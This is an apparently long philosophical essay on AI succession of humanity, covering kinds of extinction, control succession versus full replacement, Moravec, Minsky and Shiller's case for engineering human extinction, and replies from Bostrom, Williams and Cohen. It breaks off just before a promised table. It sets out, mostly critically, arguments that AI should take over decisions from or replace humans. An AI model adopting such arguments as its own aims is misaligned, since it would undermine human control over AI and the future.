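# Should AI Succeed Humanity? AI Heirs, Biological Heirs and a Lasting Record

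## What could follow humanity, and what the question asks

Humanity may one day die out, or it may survive but lose its leading place to something else. The debate over succession is about what should come next, if anything. Much of it concerns AI successors, meaning artificial systems, or populations of them, that would replace humanity as the world's main bearer of value or its main decision-maker. Some writers would welcome such successors, while others regard the prospect as a catastrophe. The two camps often mean different things by the same words.

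Philosophers came to the subject of human extinction late. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, gives two reasons. Until the early 1800s, most people in the West accepted the Great Chain of Being, a picture of nature as a complete series of creatures from which no species could disappear. Christian teaching also ruled out human extinction, because it had no place in God's plan. The naturalist Georges Cuvier and others discredited the Great Chain, and Christian belief began to decline among the educated soon afterwards. Torres calls the study of the ethics of extinction "existential ethics" and thinks philosophers began to explore its range of positions systematically only around 2015.

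### The possible heirs

An AI heir could take several very different forms. One is an upload, a human mind transferred to a computer that emulates the original brain. If the transfer succeeded, the upload would keep that person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. Engineers might also build a mind from scratch. The heir could even arise by accident. Writers on AI risk have long used the example of a system that tries to make paperclips and kills everyone for the atoms in their bodies.

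The familiar alternative is biological descendants, who might be much like people alive now or might change slowly. In *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what that word means, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns points out that *Homo sapiens* could disappear by evolving into another species of *Homo*, and she presumes that most scholars of existential risk would see nothing particularly bad in that. Change could also be fast. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) imagines genetic engineers producing a new species within one or two generations. Its members have brains linked to computers and no longer die of old age, and the remaining *Homo sapiens* eventually die out. Such cases blur the line between biological and artificial heirs, since a descendant with enough machinery in its brain is partly artificial.

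An intelligent species might also arise that descends from neither humans nor their machines. It would inherit from humanity only what it happened to find. Lavazza and Vilaça's *Human Extinction and AI* (2024) mainly proposes building robots that would carry human value past extinction, but it mentions in a note that animals that outlived humanity could evolve into self-conscious beings. Even before that, the lives of sentient animals would keep some value in the world.

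The last possibility is a lasting record, a store of knowledge, culture or genomes that people build to outlive them, with no mind to continue it. At the extreme, the record is indestructible. It seems to be useful only if somebody finds it. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that human knowledge and skills, if they endured, could be a gift to extraterrestrials who reached Earth. They mean knowledge that artificial successors carry on, but an archive could also be such a gift if the visitors could read it.

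### Two meanings of extinction

Which of these futures count as human extinction? In the 2023 essay Torres distinguishes several types. *Terminal extinction* happens when the species *Homo sapiens* dies out entirely and forever. *Final extinction* happens when the species dies out and also leaves no successors to take its place. The genetically engineered species above would therefore involve terminal extinction without final extinction, and so would a population of thinking machines that outlived its makers. If only an archive remained, the extinction would be final as well. (The word "forever" matters here: if someone later used stored genomes to bring humans back, the extinction would not have been terminal after all.)

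Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, so if the paperclip system killed everybody, humanity would not count as finally extinct, because the system would be its successor. That is no comfort, and Torres adds a further type of extinction to cover such cases. *Normative extinction* occurs when humanity has successors but they lack something that successors ought to have, such as consciousness or a certain moral status. Unlike the other two types, it depends on a value judgement, so people who disagree about what heirs ought to be like will disagree about whether it has happened.

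These distinctions matter because, as Torres notes in the 2025 article, two people can both say they oppose human extinction while one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other would welcome a superior species replacing it. They also affect how survey results can be read. Torres explained in the discussion at Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* that most of the survey assumes terminal extinction, so its results cannot directly show how much a worthy successor would lessen the loss.

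Torres also makes the harsher claim that many transhumanists (people who want to transcend human biology) and longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) are largely indifferent to the fate of *Homo sapiens* once successors exist. The definitions are useful whether or not this claim is fair. Some of the evidence for it supports only a weaker claim. For example, Nick Bostrom writes that a species that changed itself beyond recognition need not have suffered a catastrophe, but one can believe that without wishing for anyone to disappear.

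### Control succession and full replacement

AI could succeed humanity without anyone dying. In *control succession*, AI systems make the decisions that shape the future, while humans may go on living, perhaps in comfort. In *full replacement*, no humans remain and AI systems are the only heirs. In an essay, Torres describes how a dominant successor species might keep humans in a pen, as farmers keep sheep, or let them live in its homes, as dogs live in ours.

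*Successionism* is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place. The name comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who has written about the death of humanity as something to prevent. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could cause the death of all or almost all humans, and presents them as possibilities people can work to avoid. Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* uses the word for ideologies that relieve the discomfort of thinking about AI risk by treating replacement as something other than a catastrophe. The term is fairly new, and not everyone sympathetic to machine heirs accepts the label.

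Two labels from the online debate of 2026 separate versions of the view. *Control successionism* holds that human decisions and judgements should not steer the future. In its mild form, the argument is that governments have always had to be built out of people, with their usual flaws, and that provably incorruptible AI systems might allow better institutions. In its strong form, humans should not make choices about the future of the world or even their own lives, and AI systems should steer by their own volition. *Experiential successionism* is about whose experiences make a world good or bad. It holds that a universe containing AIs with experiences, but no humans or other organic life, would have moral worth and could be better than a human future.

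The two labels match control succession and full replacement only roughly. Someone could believe that an AI-only universe would be good without wanting it to replace ours. Full replacement could also happen with machines that experience nothing, and an experiential successionist would see little good in that outcome. And if a pandemic had already killed everyone, AI heirs could inherit the Earth without ever having taken over decisions from living humans.

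### Value, experience and identity

Most arguments about succession rely on a few philosophical terms. A thing has *intrinsic value* if it has worth for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if it has worth for what it brings about. A bus ticket to visit an old friend has only instrumental value, but most people would say the afternoon with the friend is good in itself. Lavazza and Vilaça add that it is fitting to favour an intrinsically valuable thing for its own sake. If humanity matters only for the happiness, art and knowledge it produces, something else that produces them might do as well, but if humanity has intrinsic value, it is much less clear that a substitute could make up for its loss.

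*Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience. A smoke detector and a person can both detect smoke, but presumably only the person experiences its smell. Torres imagines two worlds that look identical. In both, people run experiments, write poetry and spend evenings at the bar, but in one of them nobody feels anything. According to Torres, most of those who hope for digital successors would call the unfeeling world utterly valueless. On that view, a civilisation of brilliant machines without experience would be no better than an empty planet. Lavazza and Vilaça think such machines could still preserve part of what was valuable.

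*Psychological continuity* is a chain of linked memories, beliefs, desires and traits that, on some theories, makes a later being the same person as an earlier one. A woman of eighty may have forgotten her first day at school, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered that day, so the chain is unbroken. The idea matters for succession because an upload might continue a particular person's chain, whereas a machine given general human knowledge would continue a culture without being anyone who had lived. Whether copying a mind preserves the person or only produces a close likeness is a separate dispute.

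*Impartial value* counts the same whoever enjoys it, with no extra weight for one's own species or lineage. Impartially considered, a stranger's toothache is as bad as one's own daughter's, although few people would object to a parent taking only the daughter to the dentist. Finneron-Burns borrows a related contrast from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It would make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots did the reasoning and made the discoveries, but it might still matter *to us* that humans do so, because of the kinship we feel with our own kind.

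### Two standards for judging a future

A *human-centred outcome* is a future in which living humans or their biological descendants remain, judged by how well they fare. A *human-preserving outcome* is a future in which what was valuable in humanity carries on, whether or not any human is alive. The two standards give the same result for many futures, so it is easy to switch from one to the other without noticing.

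Finneron-Burns describes a future in which everyone has uploaded to machines, or else AI has become conscious, and no *Homo sapiens* remain. The machines are intelligent and cultured, have emotions and continue to make scientific discoveries. They may live longer than people do, since they cannot catch diseases. This future does well by the human-preserving standard but fails the human-centred one, because no human or biological descendant is there to fare well or badly. In her "Stupid Virus" case, an infection removes the whole population's ability to reason, and people survive without complex language, art, music or science. This future does badly by the human-preserving standard, because most of what was distinctive about humanity has gone, but a human-centred judge would have to take into account that the people might be quite content.

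The table sets out how several futures come out under these distinctions.

| Future | Terminal extinction | Final extinction | Human-centred standard | Human-preserving standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans survive but lose their reason | No | No | Depends on how they fare | Fails |
| Genetically altered descendants outlive *Homo sapiens* | Yes | No | Passes if they fare well | Passes if they keep what mattered |
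| Conscious machines continue science and culture | Yes | No | Fails | Passes |
| A paperclip-making system remains | Yes | No | Fails | Fails |
| Only an archive remains | Yes | Yes | Fails | Open to dispute |

Finneron-Burns builds the human-preserving standard into the word "humanity". She prefers a definition that requires human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and therefore concludes that intelligent life without humans would be no better than human extinction. Bostrom defines humanity more broadly, as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the philosopher Toby Ord would extend the term to any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. A definition alone cannot settle whether the world of conscious machines is worth wanting, because two people could agree on every fact about that world, call its inhabitants by different names, and still have to argue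 over its value.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether AI should succeed humanity combines at least three others. Which future would be better? Is it permissible for anyone to bring that future about? And what should people do if they cannot avoid extinction?

Asking which future is better means comparing outcomes, and it helps to separate the process of dying out, which Torres calls Going Extinct, from the state that follows, Being Extinct. Torres recounts Derek Parfit's 1984 comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing the last one percent would also prevent all future people from existing and lose all the value of their lives. AI heirs complicate his comparison because, if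 machines with good lives carried on after the last human, a good deal of future value, counted impartially, might survive.

However, people are not permitted to bring about an outcome just because it would be better. Suppose engineers could fill the Earth with machines whose lives went much better than ours, but only if humans were gone first. Someone could agree that the machines' world would be better and still deny that anyone may remove the humans. Similarly, a young family has no right to evict a widower from the large house he owns, even if they would get more joy from it than he does.

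A choice can also be permissible without making the world better. If everyone alive freely decided to have no children, and the last people died comfortably at a great age, nobody would have suffered violence or died early, and many would say that nobody had done wrong. Someone who cares about the generations that might have followed could accept all of this and still think the outcome much worse than humanity continuing.

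The answers change again if an incurable virus or irreversible climate change has made human survival impossible. Someone who ranks a human future first, and who would never let anyone displace the living, can then consistently favour building machine heirs, because the future she prefers is no longer possible and the machines would displace nobody. Lavazza and Vilaça have a slow version of this situation in mind, since a sudden catastrophe would leave no time to build successors unless people had already prepared them.

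Finneron-Burns observes that human extinction is almost certain to happen eventually. She suggests that people who care only about flourishing, science and art should perhaps worry less about delaying the end and more about ensuring that these goods outlast us. *Unpicking extinction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, supports delay as the default, with some caveats, because extinction is irreversible and waiting keeps more options open. It considers separately what humanity leaves behind, when it ends, and how its last generations live and die, so a good successor would not excuse a brutal or needlessly early end.

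## The first arguments for machine heirs, 1988 to 2017

Two of the early advocates of machine heirs were trying to build thinking machines. Hans Moravec directed a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that taught mobile robots to find their way around cluttered rooms, and Marvin Minsky helped found the field of artificial intelligence. Both described future machines as humanity's children. The philosopher Derek Shiller later made fewer predictions than they had and asked directly whether people ought to make way for such machines.

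### Moravec and the two kinds of heredity

Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, predicts a "postbiological" world in which humanity's artificial offspring have taken its place. He starts from the idea that humans inherit both genes, which pass from parent to child in DNA, and culture, which passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, more recently, machines. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, adds that, measured by information, culture is already by far the larger part of us. Culture has always needed living people to keep it going, but robots that could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves could pass it from one generation of machines to the next without us. Moravec calls this a "genetic takeover", after which, he predicts, human DNA will no longer be needed.

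In the 1991 paper, he expected robots to repeat the evolution of animal minds quickly. Machines with roughly the brain power of a reptile would arrive in the first decade of the 2000s. Later machines would learn from reward and punishment, then rehearse their actions in simulation, and by about 2040 they would also reason. After 2050, their successors could replace people in every essential task.

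These machines would inherit human skills, goals and values, much as children do at home. Moravec thought humanity's biological heritage would survive in libraries but matter much less. Individual people could also join the machines. In his best-known thought experiment, a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that behaves the same way. When the patient is satisfied with the match, the surgeon switches the program on, removes the layer and goes on to the next. Eventually the skull is empty, and the patient wakes up in a new body without having lost her train of thought.

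Moravec welcomed all this for several reasons. A person's genes usually live on in relatives, but much of what she has learned dies with her. He told the writer Charles Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, that humans are also badly built for science because they live just long enough to start figuring things out before their brains deteriorate. He expected an eventual catastrophe that humans in their present form could not survive. He also thought that people had already played out most of the interesting human stories, and asked whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera".

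It is hard to tell whether Moravec was forecasting the succession or recommending it. He writes in the book that machines will manage without us "sooner or later", but he closes by arguing that evolution is blind, that humans have gained partial sight, and that they should use it to guide evolution towards better sight still. He told Platt that people like himself were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". Yet he claimed only an "at least 50 percent" probability for his projection, and he said that the market would give everyone a choice, since nobody has to buy a housecleaning robot.

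These claims do not fit together well. If nobody can stop the development of robots, that does not make its outcome good. If people do have a choice, they do not make it by buying a robot. A man who buys a machine to clean his bathroom has not agreed to what Moravec expected later, when a bankrupt company leaves its robot factories in space and they begin to evolve without supervision.

Moravec also changed his view of what would happen to the remaining humans. In 1991 he imagined the machines expanding into space and leaving the Earth as a nature preserve, which they would subsidise. This is close to control succession. By 1995 he expected the machines to want the planet for themselves. He said humanity would not last long, although the takeover would be "swift and painless". This is full replacement, unless the simulated people he thought the machines would create out of interest in their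 own past count as human survivors.

Platt reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called Moravec's *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. *No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989), a mostly admiring review in *The New Yorker*, raises more useful objections. Moravec describes robots that receive success signals, which he calls "pleasure", and danger signals, which he calls "pain". Leithauser noticed that Moravec soon drops the quotation marks, as though a robot's signals were the same as a person's feelings. He also wondered how art would survive among beings who did not die, because we understand *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* partly by sharing the characters' helplessness before death. If he is right, machines that did not die could store every human book and still fail to inherit much of what the books meant to us.

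### Minsky and the replaceable brain

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) began his argument for machine heirs with medicine. The average human life had lengthened from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but the maximum had stayed near 115. Minsky thought biology would not get past this limit, because the body has no master plan to guide large-scale repairs. People would therefore replace failing organs and eventually have to replace the brain.

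A brain transplant would not work, since the patient would lose the knowledge and mental processes that made her who she was. Minsky instead proposed copying the function of each part of the brain closely enough that the copy had the same effects on the other parts. He thought that nanotechnology, which aims to build things atom by atom, would make this practical. A million construction machines, each making a thousand parts per second, could produce a trillion parts in under twenty minutes.

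On this account, the machines inherit first of all the knowledge of particular people, and there may be surprisingly little of it. Minsky cited research by Thomas Landauer, who found that people never learned and retained more than about two bits of information per second for long. Somebody who kept that up for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would have learned about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky also wanted to build entirely new minds, which might think a million times faster than ours and whose traits their makers could choose.

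He welcomed the change because he wanted longer life and greater wisdom. Humanity seemed to him to have reached a plateau, and he doubted that Einstein was a better scientist than Archimedes. Like Moravec, he mixed prediction with recommendation. He wrote that robots will inherit the Earth, but that they will be our children. He added that we owe our minds to all the creatures that struggled and died in the course of evolution, and that it is our job to see that their work does not end in "meaningless waste". This is a weak reason to prefer machines, because those creatures were not working towards anything that we could now betray. Even if we did owe them something, biological descendants could presumably meet that obligation as well as robots could.

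When Minsky tried out his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, though his scientist friends wanted centuries more. It worried him that so many people were resigned to dying. These informal polls were about lifespan rather than succession, but they suggest that many people did not share the wish behind his argument.

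Minsky saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace us, because he rejected the division into "us" and "them". That is reasonable for a woman who has her brain replaced bit by bit and feels at the end that she is still there. It is much less reasonable for new minds that other people would design from scratch, because she does not become such a mind when somebody switches it on.

He was also impatient with anyone who doubted that machines could be conscious. He thought philosophers who argued against it always assumed what they set out to prove, namely a "magical spark that has no detectable properties". He wrote that human thought is flexible because the brain can approach a problem in many different ways, and that if you saw a machine do that, you would certainly think it was conscious. Perhaps you would, but you could be wrong, and the heirs can enjoy their inheritance only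 if they are in fact conscious.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in *Bioethics* in 2017, concerns what people should do if such machines become possible. Its argument, which does not depend on a forecast that people will do it, is as follows.

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness.
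2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the defects that evolution gave humans, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy, so artificial lives could go much better than human ones.
3. Resources are finite, and the same land, energy and effort would produce more well-being if we spent them on artificial beings.
4. If we can make the lives of future generations much better, and it costs us relatively little, we ought to do it, even when different individuals will exist as a result.
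5. Humanity could come to an end gradually and in comfort, at a low cost to the people then alive.
6. Therefore, once we can make such beings, we should engineer our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

Shiller assumes the claims about conscious and better-designed minds, but he defends the moral principle about improving the lives of future generations, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He derives it from a more familiar principle. Suppose a government decides to burn all its coal. The decision affects who meets whom and when they have children, so in two hundred years everyone alive will be someone who would not otherwise have been born. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. Most people still think it wrong to enrich ourselves by making the future so much worse. According to Shiller, the reason must be that we chose a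 future with less well-being over one with more. If the lower well-being counts against burning the coal, he argues, higher well-being should count in favour of choosing a future with much more of it than we had planned. He adds that almost every large policy does both good and harm in the far future, so if only the harm counted, hardly any would be permissible.

One might reply that people have a duty not to make the future worse than it would otherwise be, but no duty to make it better. Shiller answers in a footnote that when the future depends entirely on our choices, it is not clear that there is a way it would otherwise go. This answer seems less convincing for extinction than for coal, because people who make no special decision about the fate of the species will go on having children, and that seems very much to be the way things would otherwise go.

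Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing to do. He rules out force and suicide, and he leaves open whether we would do anything wrong by carrying on, since people may have a right to decide what kind of children to have. But he finds it about as plausible that we should replace all the animals too, because so many of them suffer in the wild.

Shiller considers three objections. The first is that human imperfections make life better, because an achievement means little if one could not have failed. Shiller agrees that obstacles can be valuable, but he thinks it very unlikely that evolution gave us the ideal number. Parents don't keep children ignorant about money to make becoming solvent more meaningful. If some imperfection is good for a life, the designers can include the right amount.

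Another possibility is to improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller expects this to be harder than creating new beings, because human traits arise from complex interactions between genes and environment, and fixing one problem may cause others. Even perfected humans would need food and space, and he thinks artificial beings could manage with far less of both.

The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial beings could be far more varied than we are, and that if they needed only part of the Earth, the rest could return to nature. He also doubts that it is fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. Finally, he argues that if the species is valuable in itself, a few small communities of humans would be enough to preserve it. This last reply is a large concession, because humanity would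 not be extinct if those communities survived.

Shiller accepts that some readers will treat his paper as proof that one of its assumptions must be false. He thinks the most natural objections are that artificial minds may be impossible or impossible to recognise, that human value may be irreplaceable, and that we may owe future generations very little. He does not discuss some defenders of the second objection, such as the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could exchange it for something better.

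The claim that extinction would do the living little harm also needs more support than Shiller gives it. He says that the last humans need not feel lonely or desperate, since they would have their artificial offspring for company. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, lends this some support by arguing that making such beings could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. But that would comfort only people who see the machines as carrying on something of theirs, and a couple who want grandchildren may not see them that way.

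Without force, extinction would also be hard to achieve in practice, because nearly everyone would have to agree to it and keep agreeing for centuries. If each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would take about 33 generations to shrink to one. But if one person in a thousand kept having enough children to replace themselves, about eight million humans would remain indefinitely.

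### A society with nobody in it

Shiller's argument fails if the machines feel nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described such a future three years earlier in *Superintelligence*, calling it "a Disneyland with no children". He imagines a society full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything now on the planet, but with no conscious beings and nobody whose welfare matters morally.

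Such a place could arise without anyone planning it. Bostrom worries that the most productive systems may not be conscious. If unfeeling systems did the same work more cheaply, competition would favour them, and experience could disappear from the economy. Moravec told Platt that he expected the machines in space to compete until they had turned all the dead matter around them into thought, and he believed that almost everything that happened there would then be meaningful. Bostrom's example shows that meaning does not follow from competition, since machines that feel nothing could win a contest that rewards intelligence.

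One can accept Bostrom's point and still expect advanced machines to be conscious. Shiller argues that if neurons control what we do, and engineers can reproduce what neurons do, then engineers should be able to build creatures that act as we do, and it would be hard to deny that those creatures have experiences. We reason the same way about animals, whose behaviour resembles ours and comes from similar processes. But the argument is strongest for close copies of the brain, such as Moravec's surgical patient, because behaviour is weaker evidence of experience when a machine's inner workings are less like ours.

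### How sure would we have to be?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this uncertainty might enter the decision. Suppose a human future is worth 100, and an AI future is worth 1,000 if the AIs are conscious and nothing if they are not. If *p* is the probability that they are conscious, replacing humanity has an expected value of 1,000 × *p*, which equals the value of the human future when *p* is 10%. When *p* is 20%, the expected value is 200, twice that of the human future, even though there is an 80% chance that replacement would leave a world worth nothing.

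The break-even probability is the value of the human future divided by the value of the conscious AI future. If we had valued the AI future at 100,000, a probability of 0.1% would have been enough. Someone who imagines a valuable enough civilisation can therefore justify replacement despite almost any level of doubt about whether the machines would be conscious. The calculation also assumes that the worst outcome is worth nothing, but conscious machines might suffer. If their lives were as likely to be worth −1,000 as 1,000, the expected value of replacement would be zero, however sure we were that they were conscious.

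The calculation compares two finished futures and leaves out how we get from one to the other. Suppose that replacement means killing the people now alive, and that we count this as a loss of 50. The break-even probability then rises from 10% to 15%. Many people would say that this misunderstands why killing is wrong, because a good enough future can't make up for it. Shiller avoids the problem by letting humanity die out gradually instead. The calculation also ignores consent, so the answer is 200 whether everyone on Earth has agreed to the change or a single company has made it overnight. Anyone who makes an impartial argument for AI successors, as the AI researcher Matthew Barnett has, must address killing and consent separately.

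The sum also leaves out the option of waiting. A human future can still become an AI future later, but nobody can reverse an extinction. If waiting allowed people to develop a reliable test for machine consciousness, they would replace humanity only if the machines passed, and otherwise keep the human future and its value of 100.

| Probability that the AIs are conscious | Keep the human future | Replace humanity now | Wait for a reliable test |
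|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 50 | 145 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| 20% | 100 | 200 | 280 |
| 50% | 100 | 500 | 550 |

In every row, waiting has the highest expected value, but that could change if delay made the future less valuable. At a probability of 20%, replacing humanity at once would become the better bet if waiting cut the value of a conscious AI future from 1,000 to below 600. Even an imperfect test would help. With a test that gave the right answer nine times out of ten, the expected value of waiting at 20% would be 254, compared with 200 for replacing humanity at once. However, Shiller thinks it very reasonable to hold that we could never know whether we had created artificial minds. If no test could work, waiting for one would gain us nothing.

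### Are they our children?

Moravec and Minsky both rely on the comparison with children. When Platt brought up humanity's demise, Moravec replied that he did not consider it a demise. He said the robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents.

The comparison with children is partly right. People would create the machines without asking them first, as parents do, and would presumably owe them something for it. The machines would learn from us and might do better than we did, as many parents hope their children will. The lack of shared genes is a weak objection, since adoptive parents are also parents, and Moravec himself had two stepchildren.

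Moravec compares the death of one generation with the end of all of them, but when children take over from their parents, the family and the species carry on. People have always accepted the death of each generation on the understanding that there would be more people. Children also do not usually cause their parents' deaths, whereas Moravec's machines would end humanity by using the planet for their own purposes.

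Parents also do not wonder whether a newborn can feel pain, because she has the same kind of brain as they do, and she will very probably come to love somebody. A machine would have only the traits its makers managed to give it. If they can choose those traits, as Minsky and Shiller hope, they have more responsibility than parents do and more ways to go wrong. Moravec hoped for robots that love us, but he said only that the far more advanced machines in space would have a scientific interest in us, like our interest in the origins of life on Earth.

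It is also unclear who the parents are. A couple decide to have a child and then raise it, whereas a few laboratories might build the machines that replace everyone. A farmer in Peru who had never heard of the project would be a parent only in a very weak sense.

Shiller uses the comparison more carefully. He borrows a principle from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who argues that people choosing among the children they could have should select the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller extends this to the choice between biological and artificial offspring, and thinks it doesn't matter that the artificial ones would be made of silicon. He may be right about that, but a couple who follow Savulescu's advice choose only for their own family, and their daughter can decide differently when she has children. If humanity followed Shiller's advice, there would eventually be no humans left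 to reconsider it.

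## Why the continuation of humanity might matter in itself

Suppose Shiller's machines turned out to be conscious and went on doing everything worthwhile that people do, and the last human died peacefully of old age. Some philosophers would say that nothing had gone wrong. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts positions on human extinction into three families. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, so a painless and voluntary end would not be bad. On *further-loss views*, the end of humanity is an additional loss, even if it happens gently. *Pro-extinctionist views* hold that it would be better if we were gone.

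Anyone who holds a further-loss view needs to explain what the further loss is. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity carries on, many of them horribly, and that the key difference seems to be that others will survive them. Parfit's explanation is that extinction would mean the loss of all the good lives to come. But machines might live good lives too, so this gives no special reason to want humans to continue. Several philosophers have looked for a reason more specific to humans.

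### Whether the date of the end matters

Lenman (2002), in *On Becoming Extinct*, starts from the fact that humanity will eventually die out, whatever anyone does. He asks whether it would be better for this to happen later, judged impersonally and from no particular point in time. From that standpoint, a later extinction only makes human history longer. This would be an improvement if the total number of people mattered, but Lenman doubts that it does. He also denies that history has a natural narrative shape, like a play that would be spoiled without its last act. He concludes that, from this standpoint, it makes no difference when humanity dies out.

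Human extinction does matter to the people alive at the time. They may want children, pupils or readers, and would rather not be the generation with nobody after it. Lenman calls these reasons "generation-centred" and thinks other considerations can outweigh them, for example if the children would suffer badly. As the philosopher Samuel Scheffler notes in *The Afterlife* (2012), Lenman does not recommend extinction from either this standpoint or an impersonal one.

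The philosopher Toby Handfield also thinks that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial and come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He is gloomier than Lenman about the impartial reasons, which he expects will eventually favour hastening the end, so our descendants may have to choose between a duty to one another to live on and an impartial duty to stop.

Lenman's argument is weakest in its claim that the number of lives does not matter. If every good life makes the world better, an extinction a million years later is better by a million years of good lives. The difficulty with generation-centred reasons is that every generation has the same reason not to be the last, so no date for extinction is ever acceptable, even though some generation has to be the last.

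From the impersonal standpoint, nothing was lost, so AI successors would have no loss to make up for. They might still do a good deal for the last generation. Machines could help people who dreaded growing old without nurses or leaving work that nobody would continue, but they could not satisfy the wish for a baby.

### Taking humanity's side

If extinction matters only from where we stand, it may seem to matter less. Bernard Williams thought this was a mistake. In "The Human Prejudice", a lecture that appeared in print in 2006, after his death, he treats the idea of being important to the universe as a relic of an older, religious picture of the world. The universe has no opinion of us, high or low. Human beings are still important from a human point of view, which is the one we have. (The philosopher Guy Kahane has argued that we might have cosmic significance after all if we are alone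 in the universe, but Williams's argument does not need this.)

In a description printed in the University of Oregon's lecture notice, *The Human Prejudice*, Williams says that philosophers who call concern for humanity a prejudice are under "a deep misconception". He thinks they are themselves projecting human attitudes onto the universe. This fits his wider work, since according to Paul Russell's *Bernard Williams*, he spent most of his career trying to make sense of ethics without discarding it for failing to match an idealised version.

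Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who come to Earth. After studying human history, they conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will not go well until they remove us. Some humans find the aliens' reasoning persuasive and want to help. Williams thinks the rest of us could reasonably regard them as collaborators, and that the only question left at that point is which side you are on.

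The example applies to AI with few changes. Even if AI successors were wiser and kinder than humans, on Williams's view that would not settle whether humans should make way for them, because his aliens are wiser and kinder too. The main difference is that humans would have made the AIs and might have lived with them for generations. If humans came to regard the AIs as "us", the AIs would no longer be on the other side.

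However, people have often asked "Which side are you on?" when the right answer was the other side. A soldier who refuses to fire on a village may be disloyal to his country and still be right. Williams could reply that refusing to help remove your own species is very different from joining in its crimes, and this seems correct. But then an appeal to loyalty cannot settle the matter until we know what being loyal would require people to do.

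### Is loyalty to the species like racism?

Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) made the word "speciesism" widely known. Singer argues that giving someone's interests extra weight because she belongs to our species is like doing so because she shares our race or sex. He was writing about animals, but the charge also applies to anyone who prefers a human future to an equally good AI one.

Williams replies that the two kinds of reason work differently. A racist landlord who has turned away a black tenant seldom gives her race as the reason. He says that she looked unreliable, a falsehood he believes because it suits him. But a man who pulls a stranger out of a river can say "he was a human being", and nobody expects a further reason. This is a good observation about how people talk, but it doesn't justify much, because a landlord who openly said "because she was black" would be no better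 than one who made an excuse.

Many people would see nothing sinister in the sentence "our species must go on, even if others could do as well in its place". If "species" is changed to "race", it becomes a white nationalist creed. Anyone who accepts the first sentence but rejects the second has to explain the difference.

I think most of the difference lies in who gets hurt.

Preferring a human future differs from white nationalism, which threatens living people and usually rests on false beliefs about them. The preference takes nothing from anyone alive today, because the AI beings who might otherwise exist do not exist yet. It is more like the wish of parents in Wales who raise their children in Welsh so that the language will outlive them. These parents need not believe that Welsh is better than English, but it would be wrong for them to try to drive out their English-speaking neighbours.

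Wanting the human line to continue, and declining to build a replacement for it, is much more like speaking Welsh than like racism. But once conscious machines exist, counting their pain for less because they are made of silicon would be what Singer objects to. And if humans are entitled to favour a human future, conscious AIs are presumably entitled to favour an AI one, so the two would answer Williams's question differently.

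### Keeping what already exists

Williams's reason for preserving humanity appeals to its members, while G. A. Cohen's could also move an outsider. *Rescuing Conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. Cohen, a Marxist, was not defending the privileges of the rich.

Cohen describes two ways of valuing something that go beyond the amount or type of value in it. One is to value it as the particular thing it is, as someone might value an old oak and not want to replace it with a finer one. The other is to value it for its special relation to oneself, as a man might value his grandmother's ring. Cohen also suggests, more briefly, that we must accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our wishes. Mogensen lists him among those whose views support conserving humanity itself.

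1. Valuable things are not just containers for a quantity of value.
2. Someone who values a thing as the particular thing it is therefore has a reason to keep it, in addition to any reason to have more value in the world.
3. Humanity is a valuable thing of this kind.
4. Therefore, there is a reason to keep humanity even if its replacement would be worth more.

Suppose a gallery owns a painting worth 10, and an artist could scrape it down and reuse the canvas for one worth 12. If only total value matters, she should do it. Cohen would keep the old painting, and he accepts that this means ending up with less value.

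Cohen does not say how valuable the new painting would have to be, whether 15 or 1,000, to justify replacing the old one. *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that includes the essay, describes his bias as "non-absolute", so a large enough gain can presumably outweigh it. But in a draft that the philosopher Harry Brighouse quotes in *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007), Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how far this truth should guide us when it conflicts with other truths. Brighouse endorsed the draft's basic message but partly disagreed with Cohen about this.

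The answer depends on how the bias works, and there are several possibilities. The table uses invented weights, with humanity worth 100.

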